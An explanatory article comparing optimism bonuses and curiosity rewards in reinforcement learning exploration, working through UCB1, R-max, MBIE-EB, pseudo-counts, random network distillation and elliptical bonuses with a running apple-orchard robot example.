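# Are optimism bonuses just curiosity under another name?

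## What are optimism bonuses and curiosity rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can miss something better, so designers often add an exploration bonus to its reward or value estimate to make it try options it knows little about. Such bonuses come from two research traditions. One uses optimism bonuses, which follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty and make the agent act as if each poorly known option were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. The other gives the agent a curiosity reward, also called an intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or learning, regardless of whether it succeeds at the task. The two traditions sometimes arrive at the same formulas, and researchers disagree about whether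 that makes the two kinds of bonus the same thing.

### Reward, value and the need to explore

A robot picks apples in two orchards, one near and one far. Its state is the orchard it is in, and at each step it takes one of two actions, picking or trying to cross to the other orchard. After each step it receives a task reward, which defines what the agent should achieve. Here the reward is the number of kilograms it has just picked. Picking yields 1 kilogram per step in the near orchard and 3 in the far one. Trying to cross yields nothing, and it fails one time in five because the gate jams, leaving the robot where it was. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's world. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

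A robot that considered only its next reward would never cross to the far orchard. Agents therefore maximise a sum of future rewards, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, picking forever in the near orchard is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and picking forever in the far orchard is worth 30.

The value function gives each state a number: the discounted sum that the agent can expect from there if it acts in the best way. These numbers depend on one another, and the Bellman equation states how:

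V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the best available action. For the near orchard, crossing gives 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × V(near)), and solving for V(near) yields about 26.3. This is more than the 10 for staying, so the robot should cross. In larger problems, a computer can start from arbitrary values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation until the values converge. This procedure is called value iteration (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*).

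The calculation took R and T as known, but a learning agent has to estimate them from its own experience, and its choices determine what experience it gets. Suppose the robot has spent a hundred steps in the near orchard and estimates the far one's yield at zero because it has no data. If it acts on these estimates, it stays where it is and never collects the data that would correct them. A single unlucky visit to the far orchard can have the same effect. As Kaelbling and colleagues note, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can collect too little data on the best action to ever discover that it is best. Yet a robot that keeps crossing to check loses apples each time. This is the dilemma between exploring and exploiting. How much exploration is right depends partly on how long the agent has left to use what it finds.

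The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. Under the rule called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that with a constant ε, regret (the reward lost compared with always taking the best action) grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the agent never stops taking random actions. Random moves also rarely complete a long sequence of correct steps. If ten gates stood between the orchards and any wrong move sent the robot back to the start, a robot that made the right move at each gate one time in twenty would get through about once in ten trillion attempts. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, note that such random "dithering"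 can take exponentially long to find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. Optimism and curiosity are both meant to do better by steering the agent towards what it does not know.

### Optimism

The optimism tradition developed around a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent faces several slot machines with unknown average payoffs and pulls one at each step. There is only one state, so the agent's choices don't change its later options. Interval estimation, which Leslie Kaelbling developed for this setting, tracks each machine's average payoff so far and a confidence interval around it, which is a range that contains the true average with high probability. The agent then pulls the machine whose interval has the highest upper end.

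Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why it makes sense to choose the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. If every interval contains its machine's true average, a chosen machine with a narrow interval must be close to the best, because no other machine's average can lie above that upper end. If the interval is wide, the machine's average may turn out to be low, but pulling it gives the agent information it lacks and narrows the interval.

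The uncertainty in the average payoff shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls. Each payoff differs from the true average by a random amount, which can be positive or negative. When the agent adds up n independent payoffs, these errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows like √n rather than n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves a typical error proportional to √n/n, or 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding bound, a standard inequality that Strehl and Littman use, gives a 95 percent interval a half-width of about 0.14 after 100 pulls and 0.07 after 400.

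UCB1, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, turns this into a one-line rule. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. After trying every machine once, the agent computes for each an index,

index = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

where t counts all pulls so far and n counts those of that machine, and it pulls the machine with the highest index. Say that after 100 pulls machine A has averaged 0.60 over 80 of them and machine B 0.50 over the other 20. A's index is 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, and B's is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The agent pulls B, although B looks worse, because far less evidence supports its low average. The logarithm in the numerator makes the margin of a neglected machine creep upwards, so that a bad start never rules a machine out for good.

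The proof shows that, in n pulls, the method is expected to choose a machine whose average payout is Δ below the best at most (8 ln n)/Δ² times, plus a small constant. For two machines that pay out 90 and 60 percent of the time, the expected number of wrong pulls is at most about 1,030 in 100,000. Regret therefore grows only logarithmically, and Lai and Robbins had already shown that no method can make it grow more slowly in the long run. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, a version of ε-greedy that lowers ε over time almost always performed best when they tuned it optimally for each problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they tuned it badly.

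When there are many states, an agent must also plan how to reach the ones it knows little about. The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) does this with a deliberately false model. In the model, every action the agent has not yet tried often enough gives the maximum possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where every action gives that reward forever. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action a set number of times, it replaces the assumptions about that action with the outcome frequencies it has observed.

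Suppose the apple robot knows the near orchard, has never crossed, and knows that no place yields more than 5 kilograms a step. Under the fiction, at the discount used above, crossing is worth 50 and staying is worth 10, so the robot crosses. (Brafman and Tennenholtz use average reward instead of a discount, but the same reasoning applies.) Either the robot's policy then does about as well in the real world as the best policy could, or it leads the robot with good probability to something unknown, and the robot learns. Because the number of things to learn is limited, the agent reaches near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier researchers had used the same optimism without a proof, and the 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues lists it under "ad-hoc techniques".

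R-max is all or nothing: an action is unknown and wonderful, or known and ordinary. MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, makes the transition gradual. Strehl and Littman had a fuller method, MBIE, that keeps separate confidence intervals for the rewards and for the transition probabilities and searches them for the most favourable world. MBIE-EB replaces the search with a single added term:

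Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ · Σ T̂(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. R̂ and T̂ are the averages the agent has observed, n(s,a) is the number of times it has taken that action in that state, and β is a constant. The last term is the count bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.1 for a hundredth pick in the near orchard and 0.5 for a fourth pick in the far orchard. Because the bonus is part of the Bellman equation, it also affects the estimated values of earlier actions. A large bonus in the far orchard raises the estimated value of crossing, whether the way there has one gate or ten.

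Strehl and Littman prove that this algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes"), which means that, with high probability, the agent is near-optimal in its true environment on all but a polynomially bounded number of steps. The guarantee doesn't specify when the bad steps occur. They may come late, because an agent can take arbitrarily long to reach some remote region, and it will make mistakes once it is there.

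The formula is still used; *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, builds its algorithm on MBIE-EB. But the meaning of β has changed. In the theory, β has to be large enough for the optimism to hold, and a natural choice for the whole bonus scales with the largest reward and the length of the planning horizon. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace tables of values, engineers instead tune β for each task, as *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (2018) observes. A tuned β may no longer correspond to any confidence interval, so the bonus can lose part of its connection to the evidence even though the formula is unchanged.

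### Curiosity

Research on curiosity began with the problem of improving an agent's predictions. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a world model, which learns to predict the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". Earlier systems often trained their world models on random behaviour, which wastes time on parts of the world that the model already predicts well or has little prospect of predicting better.

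Schmidhuber's first proposal was to reward the agent whenever the world model's prediction and reality disagree. The agent seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, the errors and the reward shrink, and the agent becomes "bored" and moves on. The scheme fails when outcomes are random, because the model keeps making errors and the agent keeps being rewarded for them. Later writers call this the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber's second proposal therefore rewards improvement. A confidence module learns how reliable the world model's predictions are, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that reliability. Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon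 concentrated on the states where there was something to learn.

Later work widened the list of things that can earn a curiosity reward. Four of them recur, and each has its own formula.

| Payment for | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | ½ · ‖x − x̂‖² | Squared distance between the observation x and the model's prediction x̂ |
| Learning progress | eₙ − eₙ₊₁ | Fall in the model's error after one more observation |
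| Information gain | KL(posterior ‖ prior) | How far the observation changes the agent's beliefs |
| Novelty | 1/√N(s) | Rarity of state s, which the agent has visited N(s) times |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possibilities, where p is the new belief and q is the old one. If the robot thinks the far orchard is equally likely to be ripe or bare, one look shows which it is and yields one bit of information gain, while a second look yields none.

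These rewards often go together, because an agent usually predicts badly and learns fast in a place it has never seen, but they can differ. Suppose the robot finds a new row of trees exactly like the rows it knows. It gets the full novelty reward but no prediction-error reward, because its model was right. Now suppose a sprinkler follows a timetable too intricate for the robot's model. After a thousand visits the novelty reward has almost gone, but the prediction-error reward is as large as on the first day. The learning-progress reward is zero until the model begins to learn the pattern. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) sorts the most widely used methods into two families, those that reward novelty and those that reward prediction error, neither of which measures learning directly.

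Whatever the payment is for, it usually reaches the agent in the same way:

r_total = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. Schmidhuber's 1991 system already had this form, with β equal to 1, and used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the total. Such an algorithm doesn't need to separate the reward for apples from the reward for surprise.

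### One thing or two?

If r_intrinsic is set to 1/√n, the common form becomes the MBIE-EB bonus, so an agent that receives only the final number can't distinguish an optimism bonus from a curiosity reward. Their derivations have little in common, though. The optimism bonus is derived from a confidence interval around a task reward, while the curiosity reward comes from the aim of rewarding the agent for visiting states it has rarely visited.

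Researchers have mixed the two vocabularies for just as long. Kaelbling and colleagues list Schmidhuber's curiosity-driven exploration among the techniques that rest on optimism in the face of uncertainty, and Brafman and Tennenholtz repeat the classification when they present R-max as the first formal justification of that bias. Conversely, *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes the bonuses of both UCB methods and MBIE-EB as intrinsic rewards. Shared labels are weak evidence that the two ideas are the same, since one name can cover two mechanisms, but they show that specialists have not found the distinction obvious.

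The dispute is therefore whether exploration by optimism differs in kind from curiosity, or only in how people describe it and how fast the bonus fades. Some people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, propose replacing open-ended curiosity in capable agents with bounded exploration that serves only the task. This helps only if the replacement differs from curiosity, and a bonus that uses the same formula but derives it differently might not.

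The boldest answer is that optimism bonuses and curiosity rewards are the same. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) offer what they call formal evidence that the two traditions are "two sides of the same coin". They connect them with the pseudo-count, a visit count inferred from how much the probability a model assigns to an observation rises after the model sees it once more. This lets them relate information gain to count bonuses in one inequality. The result does not by itself cover an agent rewarded for raw prediction error.

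Others see a difference in kind, though they disagree about what it is. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines intrinsically motivated methods as those that choose exploratory actions without regard to task reward, whereas optimism methods add a bonus to it. Applied strictly, this definition classifies a method by how it uses a bonus, not by the bonus's formula. Any curiosity reward used in r_task + β · r_intrinsic is also added to a task reward, and the survey accordingly discusses some prediction-error methods under optimism.

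O'Donoghue and colleagues look instead at what the agent is uncertain about. They consider uncertainty about the estimated value function, that is, about how much task reward the agent can expect, more fundamental than a count of how often the agent has been somewhere. This supports a real distinction between exploring for the task and exploring for its own sake, but it also divides optimism methods from one another, because MBIE-EB uses plain counts. They also describe their own method as closely connected to both optimism and intrinsic motivation.

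R-max suggests another way to draw the distinction, between an agent's beliefs and its goals. Its agent pursues only task reward, and it explores because its model of the world is too optimistic. A curious agent can have an accurate model and still explore, because it is rewarded for exploring. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not draw this contrast, and they group Schmidhuber's method with their own, which counts against it.

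The third answer, from *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), evaluates bonuses from both traditions by the value of information, which is the extra task reward an ideal agent can expect because of what it has learned. That value is usually too hard to compute exactly, so designers reward the agent for something easier to measure that tends to rise with it. On this account, a bonus from either tradition works where it tracks the value of information and misleads the agent where it does not. The paper still partly separates the two traditions. It classes counts, prediction error and information gain together as signals of the value of information alone, and puts optimism bonuses in a separate class because they also correct for initial guesses that are too low about how much reward a state offers.

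## How far does the mathematics make them the same?

The best mathematical argument that optimism bonuses and curiosity are the same comes from Bellemare and colleagues in 2016. The count bonus in MBIE-EB requires a visit count, but an agent that sees the world through a camera or a game screen hardly ever sees the same image twice, so almost every image has a count of zero and looks equally new. To solve this, they introduced the pseudo-count, a number that behaves like a count but also rises when the agent sees something similar.

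### From predictions to counts

Suppose the apple robot sorts each tree it passes into one of four varieties. It keeps a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible observation on the basis of the observations so far. Write ρ for the probability the model now gives to "russet", and ρ′ for the probability it would give after one more russet. If the model simply counted, with N̂ russets among n̂ trees, the two probabilities would be

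ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues impose these two equations on any density model, including one that keeps no counts, and solve for N̂. The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives N̂ρ′/ρ + ρ′ = N̂ + 1, and collecting the terms in N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The less one more russet changes the prediction, the smaller the denominator and the larger the pseudo-count. After many russets, one more hardly changes the prediction, so the pseudo-count is large.

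Suppose the robot has passed six trees, two of them russets, and its model uses add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary tree of each of the four varieties so that no variety has zero probability. Then ρ = (2 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.300 and ρ′ = (3 + 1)/(7 + 4) = 0.364, and the formula gives N̂ = 3, which is the two real russets plus the imaginary one. The calculation uses only the two probabilities, so it also works for a model of game screens that contains no counts. If that model treats similar screens alike, seeing one raises the probability of the others, so a screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero.

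### From counts to information gain

The same two probabilities also give a measure of learning called prediction gain, which is the rise in the logarithm of the probability, ln ρ′ − ln ρ. For the russet it is ln(0.364/0.300) = 0.192 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

Information gain requires a model that assigns weights to several hypotheses. With add-one smoothing, the hypotheses are all the possible mixes of the four varieties, and the robot starts by treating them as equally likely. When it sees a russet, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the weight of each hypothesis by p/ρ, where p is the share of russets under that hypothesis. The information gain is the divergence between the new weights and the old, which is the average of ln(p/ρ) under the new weights. In the example, the average of ln p is −(1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10) = −1.096 and ln ρ is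 −1.204, so the information gain is 0.108 nats.

The central theorem of Bellemare and colleagues puts these quantities in order:

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂,  and also  prediction gain ≤ 1/√N̂

For the russet, the first chain reads 0.108 ≤ 0.192 ≤ 0.333, and the last inequality reads 0.192 ≤ 0.577.

Each inequality has a short proof. For models like the robot's, prediction gain equals information gain plus a second divergence, between the agent's beliefs after this russet and its beliefs after one more. Here the information gain is 0.108 and the second divergence is 0.084, which add up to the prediction gain of 0.192. A divergence is never negative, so information gain can't exceed prediction gain. For the inequalities involving the pseudo-count, we can rewrite its formula as 1/N̂ = (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′), where PG is the prediction gain. The denominator is at most 1, and e^x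 − 1 is at least x and at least x² for any x above zero. So 1/N̂ is at least PG and at least PG², and taking the square root of the second bound shows that PG is at most 1/√N̂.

The quantity 1/√N̂ has the same form as MBIE-EB's bonus, so the theorem links an optimism bonus to a curiosity reward. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ makes an agent explore at least as much as an information-gain bonus would. With a table of states, where the pseudo-count is the ordinary count, the known guarantees also hold for this bonus.

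### How much the inequalities prove

An upper bound is much weaker than an equality. A bonus of zero also lies below 1/√N̂, but it doesn't reward novelty at all. How close the quantities are depends on how much data the agent has. Suppose the robot has passed 600 trees, 200 of them russets, with the same proportions as before.

| Quantity for one more russet | 2 russets in 6 trees | 200 russets in 600 trees |
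|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.108 | 0.0017 |
| Prediction gain | 0.192 | 0.0033 |
| 1/N̂ | 0.333 | 0.0050 |
| 1/√N̂ | 0.577 | 0.0705 |

The first three quantities all shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N̂. The optimism bonus shrinks much more slowly. It is about five times as large as the information gain at first and about 42 times as large after 600 trees. No fixed weight β can make the two bonuses agree, because a weight that matches them early won't match them later.

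Combining their theorem with a result by Kolter and Ng, Bellemare and colleagues conclude that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour in the PAC-MDP sense. So although their paper calls the traditions two sides of one coin, it also identifies a guarantee that only one of them has. However, they also cite work by Orseau and colleagues showing that an agent that maximises the sum of all its future information gains, rather than only the immediate gain, does end up behaving optimally.

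The two bonuses are also based on uncertainty about different things. MBIE-EB's bonus covers uncertainty about rewards and about where actions lead. A density model predicts only how often each observation occurs, regardless of the order of events. In a table of states this makes little difference, because the same visits supply the evidence for both. With images the two kinds of uncertainty can differ, since a model may quickly learn how common a type of screen is before the agent has learned much about what its actions do there.

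The guarantees also cover only tables of states, for which Bellemare and colleagues prove that the ratio of pseudo-count to real count approaches 1. They tried the method on images with the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then rose in step with the real count. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and in a different ratio to each other. Tuning β can correct the overall scale but not the ratio, so the bonus favours some places more than their real counts justify. Bellemare and colleagues said they were confident that similar guarantees could be proved beyond tables, but did not prove them.

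### The missing square root

A newer result replaces the loose inequality with something closer to an identity. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, compare optimism with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent values an action for its expected reward and the information it should yield. They show that information gain about transitions shrinks like 1/n over n visits, whereas a margin wide enough to keep the agent optimistic can shrink no faster than 1/√n. In their comparison, information gain is to a valid margin what a variance is to a standard deviation.

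The reason is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that converts information into error. Suppose the robot's model gives one distribution over next states and the true distribution differs from it by a divergence of D nats. The model's estimate of the expected value of the next state can then be wrong by at most

(highest value − lowest value) × √(D/2)

Suppose the robot thinks the gate jams three times in ten, but it really jams two times in ten. The divergence D is 0.026 nats. Being in the far orchard is worth about 3.7 more than being in the near one, so the error is at most 3.7 × √(0.026/2) = 0.42. The actual error is 0.1 × 3.7 = 0.37, so the bound is fairly tight. The robot doesn't know the true distribution, but if it averages D over all the distributions it still considers possible, the result is exactly the information it can expect to gain from one more attempt.

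Multiplying the square root of expected information gain by the range of values and a logarithmic factor therefore gives the main term of a valid optimism margin. This connection is stronger than the one in the 2016 theorem, because it shows how to convert a curiosity reward into an optimism bonus. The conversion also changes the agent's behaviour, since the square root lets Kandemir and Çelikok prove a regret bound.

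The converted margin still covers more than the margins of the most precise optimistic methods. It covers errors in the whole distribution of next states, whatever those states are worth, while theirs cover only the error in the particular values the agent is using. The wider coverage worsens the regret bound by a factor of √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The paper reports no advantage in return when the task is fixed. The wider margin helps when someone chooses new tasks after looking at the agent's data, because a margin that holds for every possible value function also holds for those of the new tasks.

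### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) is one of the most popular curiosity rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it maps each observation to an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent sees, and its squared error is the curiosity reward. RND uses neither counts nor explicit beliefs, but training on one observation also reduces the error on similar ones, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen little like the current observation before.

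"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports a test of this on images of handwritten digits. A predictor was trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, with the total number of images held constant and the share of the other digit varied. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit rose. The paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited to represent it, and imperfect training. A fixed target that the predictor can represent removes the second and third. The remaining error comes from too little data, which is the only cause a designer wants to measure, and from imperfect training.

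That leaves open how fast the reward falls with visits. If each visit removed a tenth of the remaining error, the squared error would fall to 12 percent of its starting value after 10 visits and to less than a billionth after 100. A 1/√n bonus would still be at 10 percent after 100 visits. A different learning rate would give a different curve. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) criticizes RND because the rate at which its bonus falls depends on the details of how the network learns, and because the bonus's scale has no clear meaning.

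They also made a similar setup produce exact counts. Their network predicts a coin flip, scored +1 or −1, instead of a fixed target, and the agent makes a new flip on each visit to a state. The flips are unpredictable, so the best the network can do is output their average for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits the four equally likely pairs of flips have averages of 1, 0, 0 and −1, whose squares average 1/2. After n visits the expected square is 1/n, and its square root, 1/√n, is the count bonus. Using many coins at once makes the estimate steadier. Unlike the model behind density-model pseudo-counts, the coin-flip network doesn't have to output proper probabilities, always raise the probability of what it has just seen, or update exactly once per visit. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025)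 uses such a network to estimate how often a language model in training has already produced a given response to a given prompt.

The coin-flip network estimates an average of random labels, which converges at a rate of 1/√n after n visits. RND differs from a true count because its labels are not random, so in principle its network could learn them from a single visit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) connects the two designs with a target whose outputs follow a normal distribution. Its method estimates visit counts, and it becomes RND when the spread of the distribution shrinks to zero.

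RND can also be linked to uncertainty without using counts. A common way to measure a network's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting weights, and see how much their predictions disagree. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected squared error equals the variance of such an ensemble, up to a constant factor. With a specially built target, the errors instead follow the spread of an exact Bayesian posterior, the beliefs an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. In an experiment with 10 training points, the gap between RND's errors and the ensemble's variance shrank steadily as the networks grew wider.

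In these formulas, the variance depends on the inputs the networks have seen, not on the labels they learned. RND's error therefore measures uncertainty about the immediate reward as well as it measures uncertainty about anything else the same kind of network could learn from the same observations. This supports the claim that a novelty reward can be an uncertainty estimate. As with information gain, though, RND's bonus is a variance rather than the standard deviation that optimism requires.

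The proof also assumes that training runs to convergence on a fixed dataset. Under that assumption, the error on an observation in the data is zero whether the agent has seen it once or a thousand times. So RND matches an ensemble under conditions where its error no longer reflects visit counts. In practice, the error falls with repeated visits because training has not finished. Zanger and colleagues also note that their theory differs from practice because infinitely wide networks do not learn new features as real ones do, and a reinforcement learning agent's data keep changing as it explores.

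Some recent agents explicitly use this kind of error as an optimism bonus. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, start with a fixed random function and train a network to cancel it wherever the agent has been. The remainder is a novelty signal, much like RND's. Another network estimates how much novelty the agent can reach later, and the agent adds this to the estimated task value to form an upper confidence bound. The method also works in tests without a task reward, where only the novelty signal is left. The agent in *SOMBRL* (2025) normally combines task reward with a reward for uncertainty in its model of the world. With the task reward set to zero, the agent becomes purely curious, and the paper proves a bound on how quickly its uncertainty shrinks. In both papers, the same quantity serves as an optimism bonus when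 there is a task reward and as a curiosity reward when there isn't.

### Elliptical bonuses

Counts can also be extended to continuous observations with linear algebra. The E3B method of Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and pays the bonus

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s),  where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

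The sum runs over the states the agent has already visited in the current episode, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is large when the new state's features point in a direction that earlier states rarely covered.

The bonus equals 1/n, where n is the number of steps spent in a state, if the features are one-hot (zero everywhere except for a single 1 that marks the state) and λ is small enough to ignore. Suppose the near orchard is (1, 0) and the far orchard is (0, 1). After four steps in the near orchard and one in the far, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 1/4 and 1 on the diagonal. The bonus is the entry for the current state, which is 1/4 in the near orchard and 1 in the far one. If the robot then finds a third orchard that resembles both, with features (0.6, 0.8), its bonus there is 0.36 × 1/4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.73, as if it had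 already been there about 1.4 times, although a plain count would be zero.

This generalisation matters because a plain count is useless if every observation is unique. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose camera picks up clocks, television pictures and trees moving outside the window. A count-based method failed completely when they tested it on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games in which each observation includes a clock. Counting only the agent's position solved one task and failed on another, while counting only the game's text messages failed on the first and solved the second. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) puts counts of positions, counts of messages and elliptical bonuses in one framework, where they differ mainly in the features they use. The features determine what the agent treats as already known,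 and neither tradition's formula specifies which features to use. E3B learns features that help to predict the agent's own actions, so they capture what it can control, whether or not that affects the task.

In linear regression, φᵀC⁻¹φ is proportional to the variance of a prediction, and optimistic algorithms for linear problems use its square root as their margin. E3B omits the square root, so its bonus falls like 1/n. It also resets C at the start of every episode, which makes sense in the games it was built for, where the layout changes each episode. But the bonus then measures uncertainty accurately only for an agent that has forgotten everything before the current episode. In an unchanging environment, an optimistic algorithm would keep the data from earlier episodes, and its bonus would continue to shrink.

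### A reward derived from uncertainty

All of these methods began as rewards for novelty or information, and the link to uncertainty came later or through an extra step. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the other direction. Their agent begins with a prior, a probability for each world it might be in, and updates it with experience. Ideally it would plan with all its possible future beliefs in mind, but this is usually too much computation. It plans in the average of the possible worlds instead, and a bonus makes up for what the average leaves out:

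bonus = β_R · σ_R + β_P · √(Σ σ²_P)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the reward, and the sum adds up the variances of its beliefs about the probability of each next state. The paper calls the task reward plus this bonus an "internal reward", as a researcher on curiosity might, but it also proves that the bonus makes the agent optimistic. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity can lie more than a given number of standard deviations from its mean. If the weights are large enough, the bonus therefore covers the gap between the average world and the true one, and the agent's value estimates are, with high probability, at least as high as the true values.

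The proof also shows where counts come from. Suppose the robot's beliefs about each action are independent and follow the Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for unknown probabilities, which also underlies add-one smoothing. The second term then becomes √(Σ P(1 − P)/(n + 1)), where P is the estimated probability of each next state. For the gate, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this is 0.2 after 7 attempts and 0.1 after 31. Because the term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the authors say they have in effect rederived MBIE-EB by Bayesian methods.

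With different prior knowledge, the uncertainty bonus no longer depends on the visit count. If the robot knows that the gate always does the same thing, it learns everything about the gate from one attempt. Its uncertainty bonus then drops to zero, while a count bonus would keep rewarding it for trying again. One attempt can also remove uncertainty about other places. So a visit count stands in for uncertainty only under particular assumptions, above all that outcomes are random and that what happens in one place reveals nothing about another.

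This was tested in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which the agent explores a dark cave of 16 squares with a bow and a single arrow. Killing the monster earns 1 point, each step loses 0.01, and walking into a pit or the monster ends the game. A breeze or a stench warns of danger in a neighbouring square, so each clue changes the agent's beliefs about several squares. All the agents had the same correct prior, and their bonuses were tuned. The variance bonus earned an average of 0.51 points per game, against 0.29 for both 1/√n and 1/n and 0.27 for no bonus. The proof of optimism requires the bonus to have a weight that grows with the number of states, but the best weight in the experiment was only 0.24. The score is therefore evidence that the variance is a useful signal, but it doesn't test the guarantee of optimism.

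Some curiosity rewards are thus uncertainty estimates of the kind that optimism uses, though they always need a suitable weight and often need a square root taken first. Others are not, because randomness in the world can keep them from fading, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *RLeXplore*, a software library by Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), sorts methods in a similar way. It classes pseudo-counts, RND and E3B as counting methods, and reserves "curiosity" for methods based on predicting what happens next.

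The cave gives a reason to doubt that agents with the same estimate of uncertainty are alike. One competitor there, BOSS, was optimistic without a bonus. It drew 20 possible caves from its beliefs and planned as if it could choose which of them was real. It chose a cave where the monster stood straight ahead and fired its only arrow on the first move. It averaged 0.18 points, less than the agent with no bonus at all. The agent with the variance bonus gathered clues first, and sometimes kept mapping pits after it had worked out where the monster was.

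## Is the bonus a belief about the task or a reward in its own right?

The BOSS agent in Hunt the Wumpus acted on a hopeful belief about where the monster was. This suggests that the two traditions differ in kind. An optimistic agent expects task reward in places it doesn't know, while a curious agent earns a reward for going there. If the apple robot, using R-max, expects 5 kilograms a step in the far orchard and finds 3, it drops the expectation that led it there. A robot with a novelty reward gets that reward however many apples it finds.

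### Telling the agent everything

The difference becomes clearer if we imagine telling the robot the true rewards and transition probabilities for every action before it has finished exploring. Would it keep exploring?

An agent with a genuine confidence interval stops. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that keep a set of plausible transition probabilities and plan for the most favourable of them. This optimism is worth a bonus of

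bonus(s,a) = max over plausible p of Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)] · V(s′)

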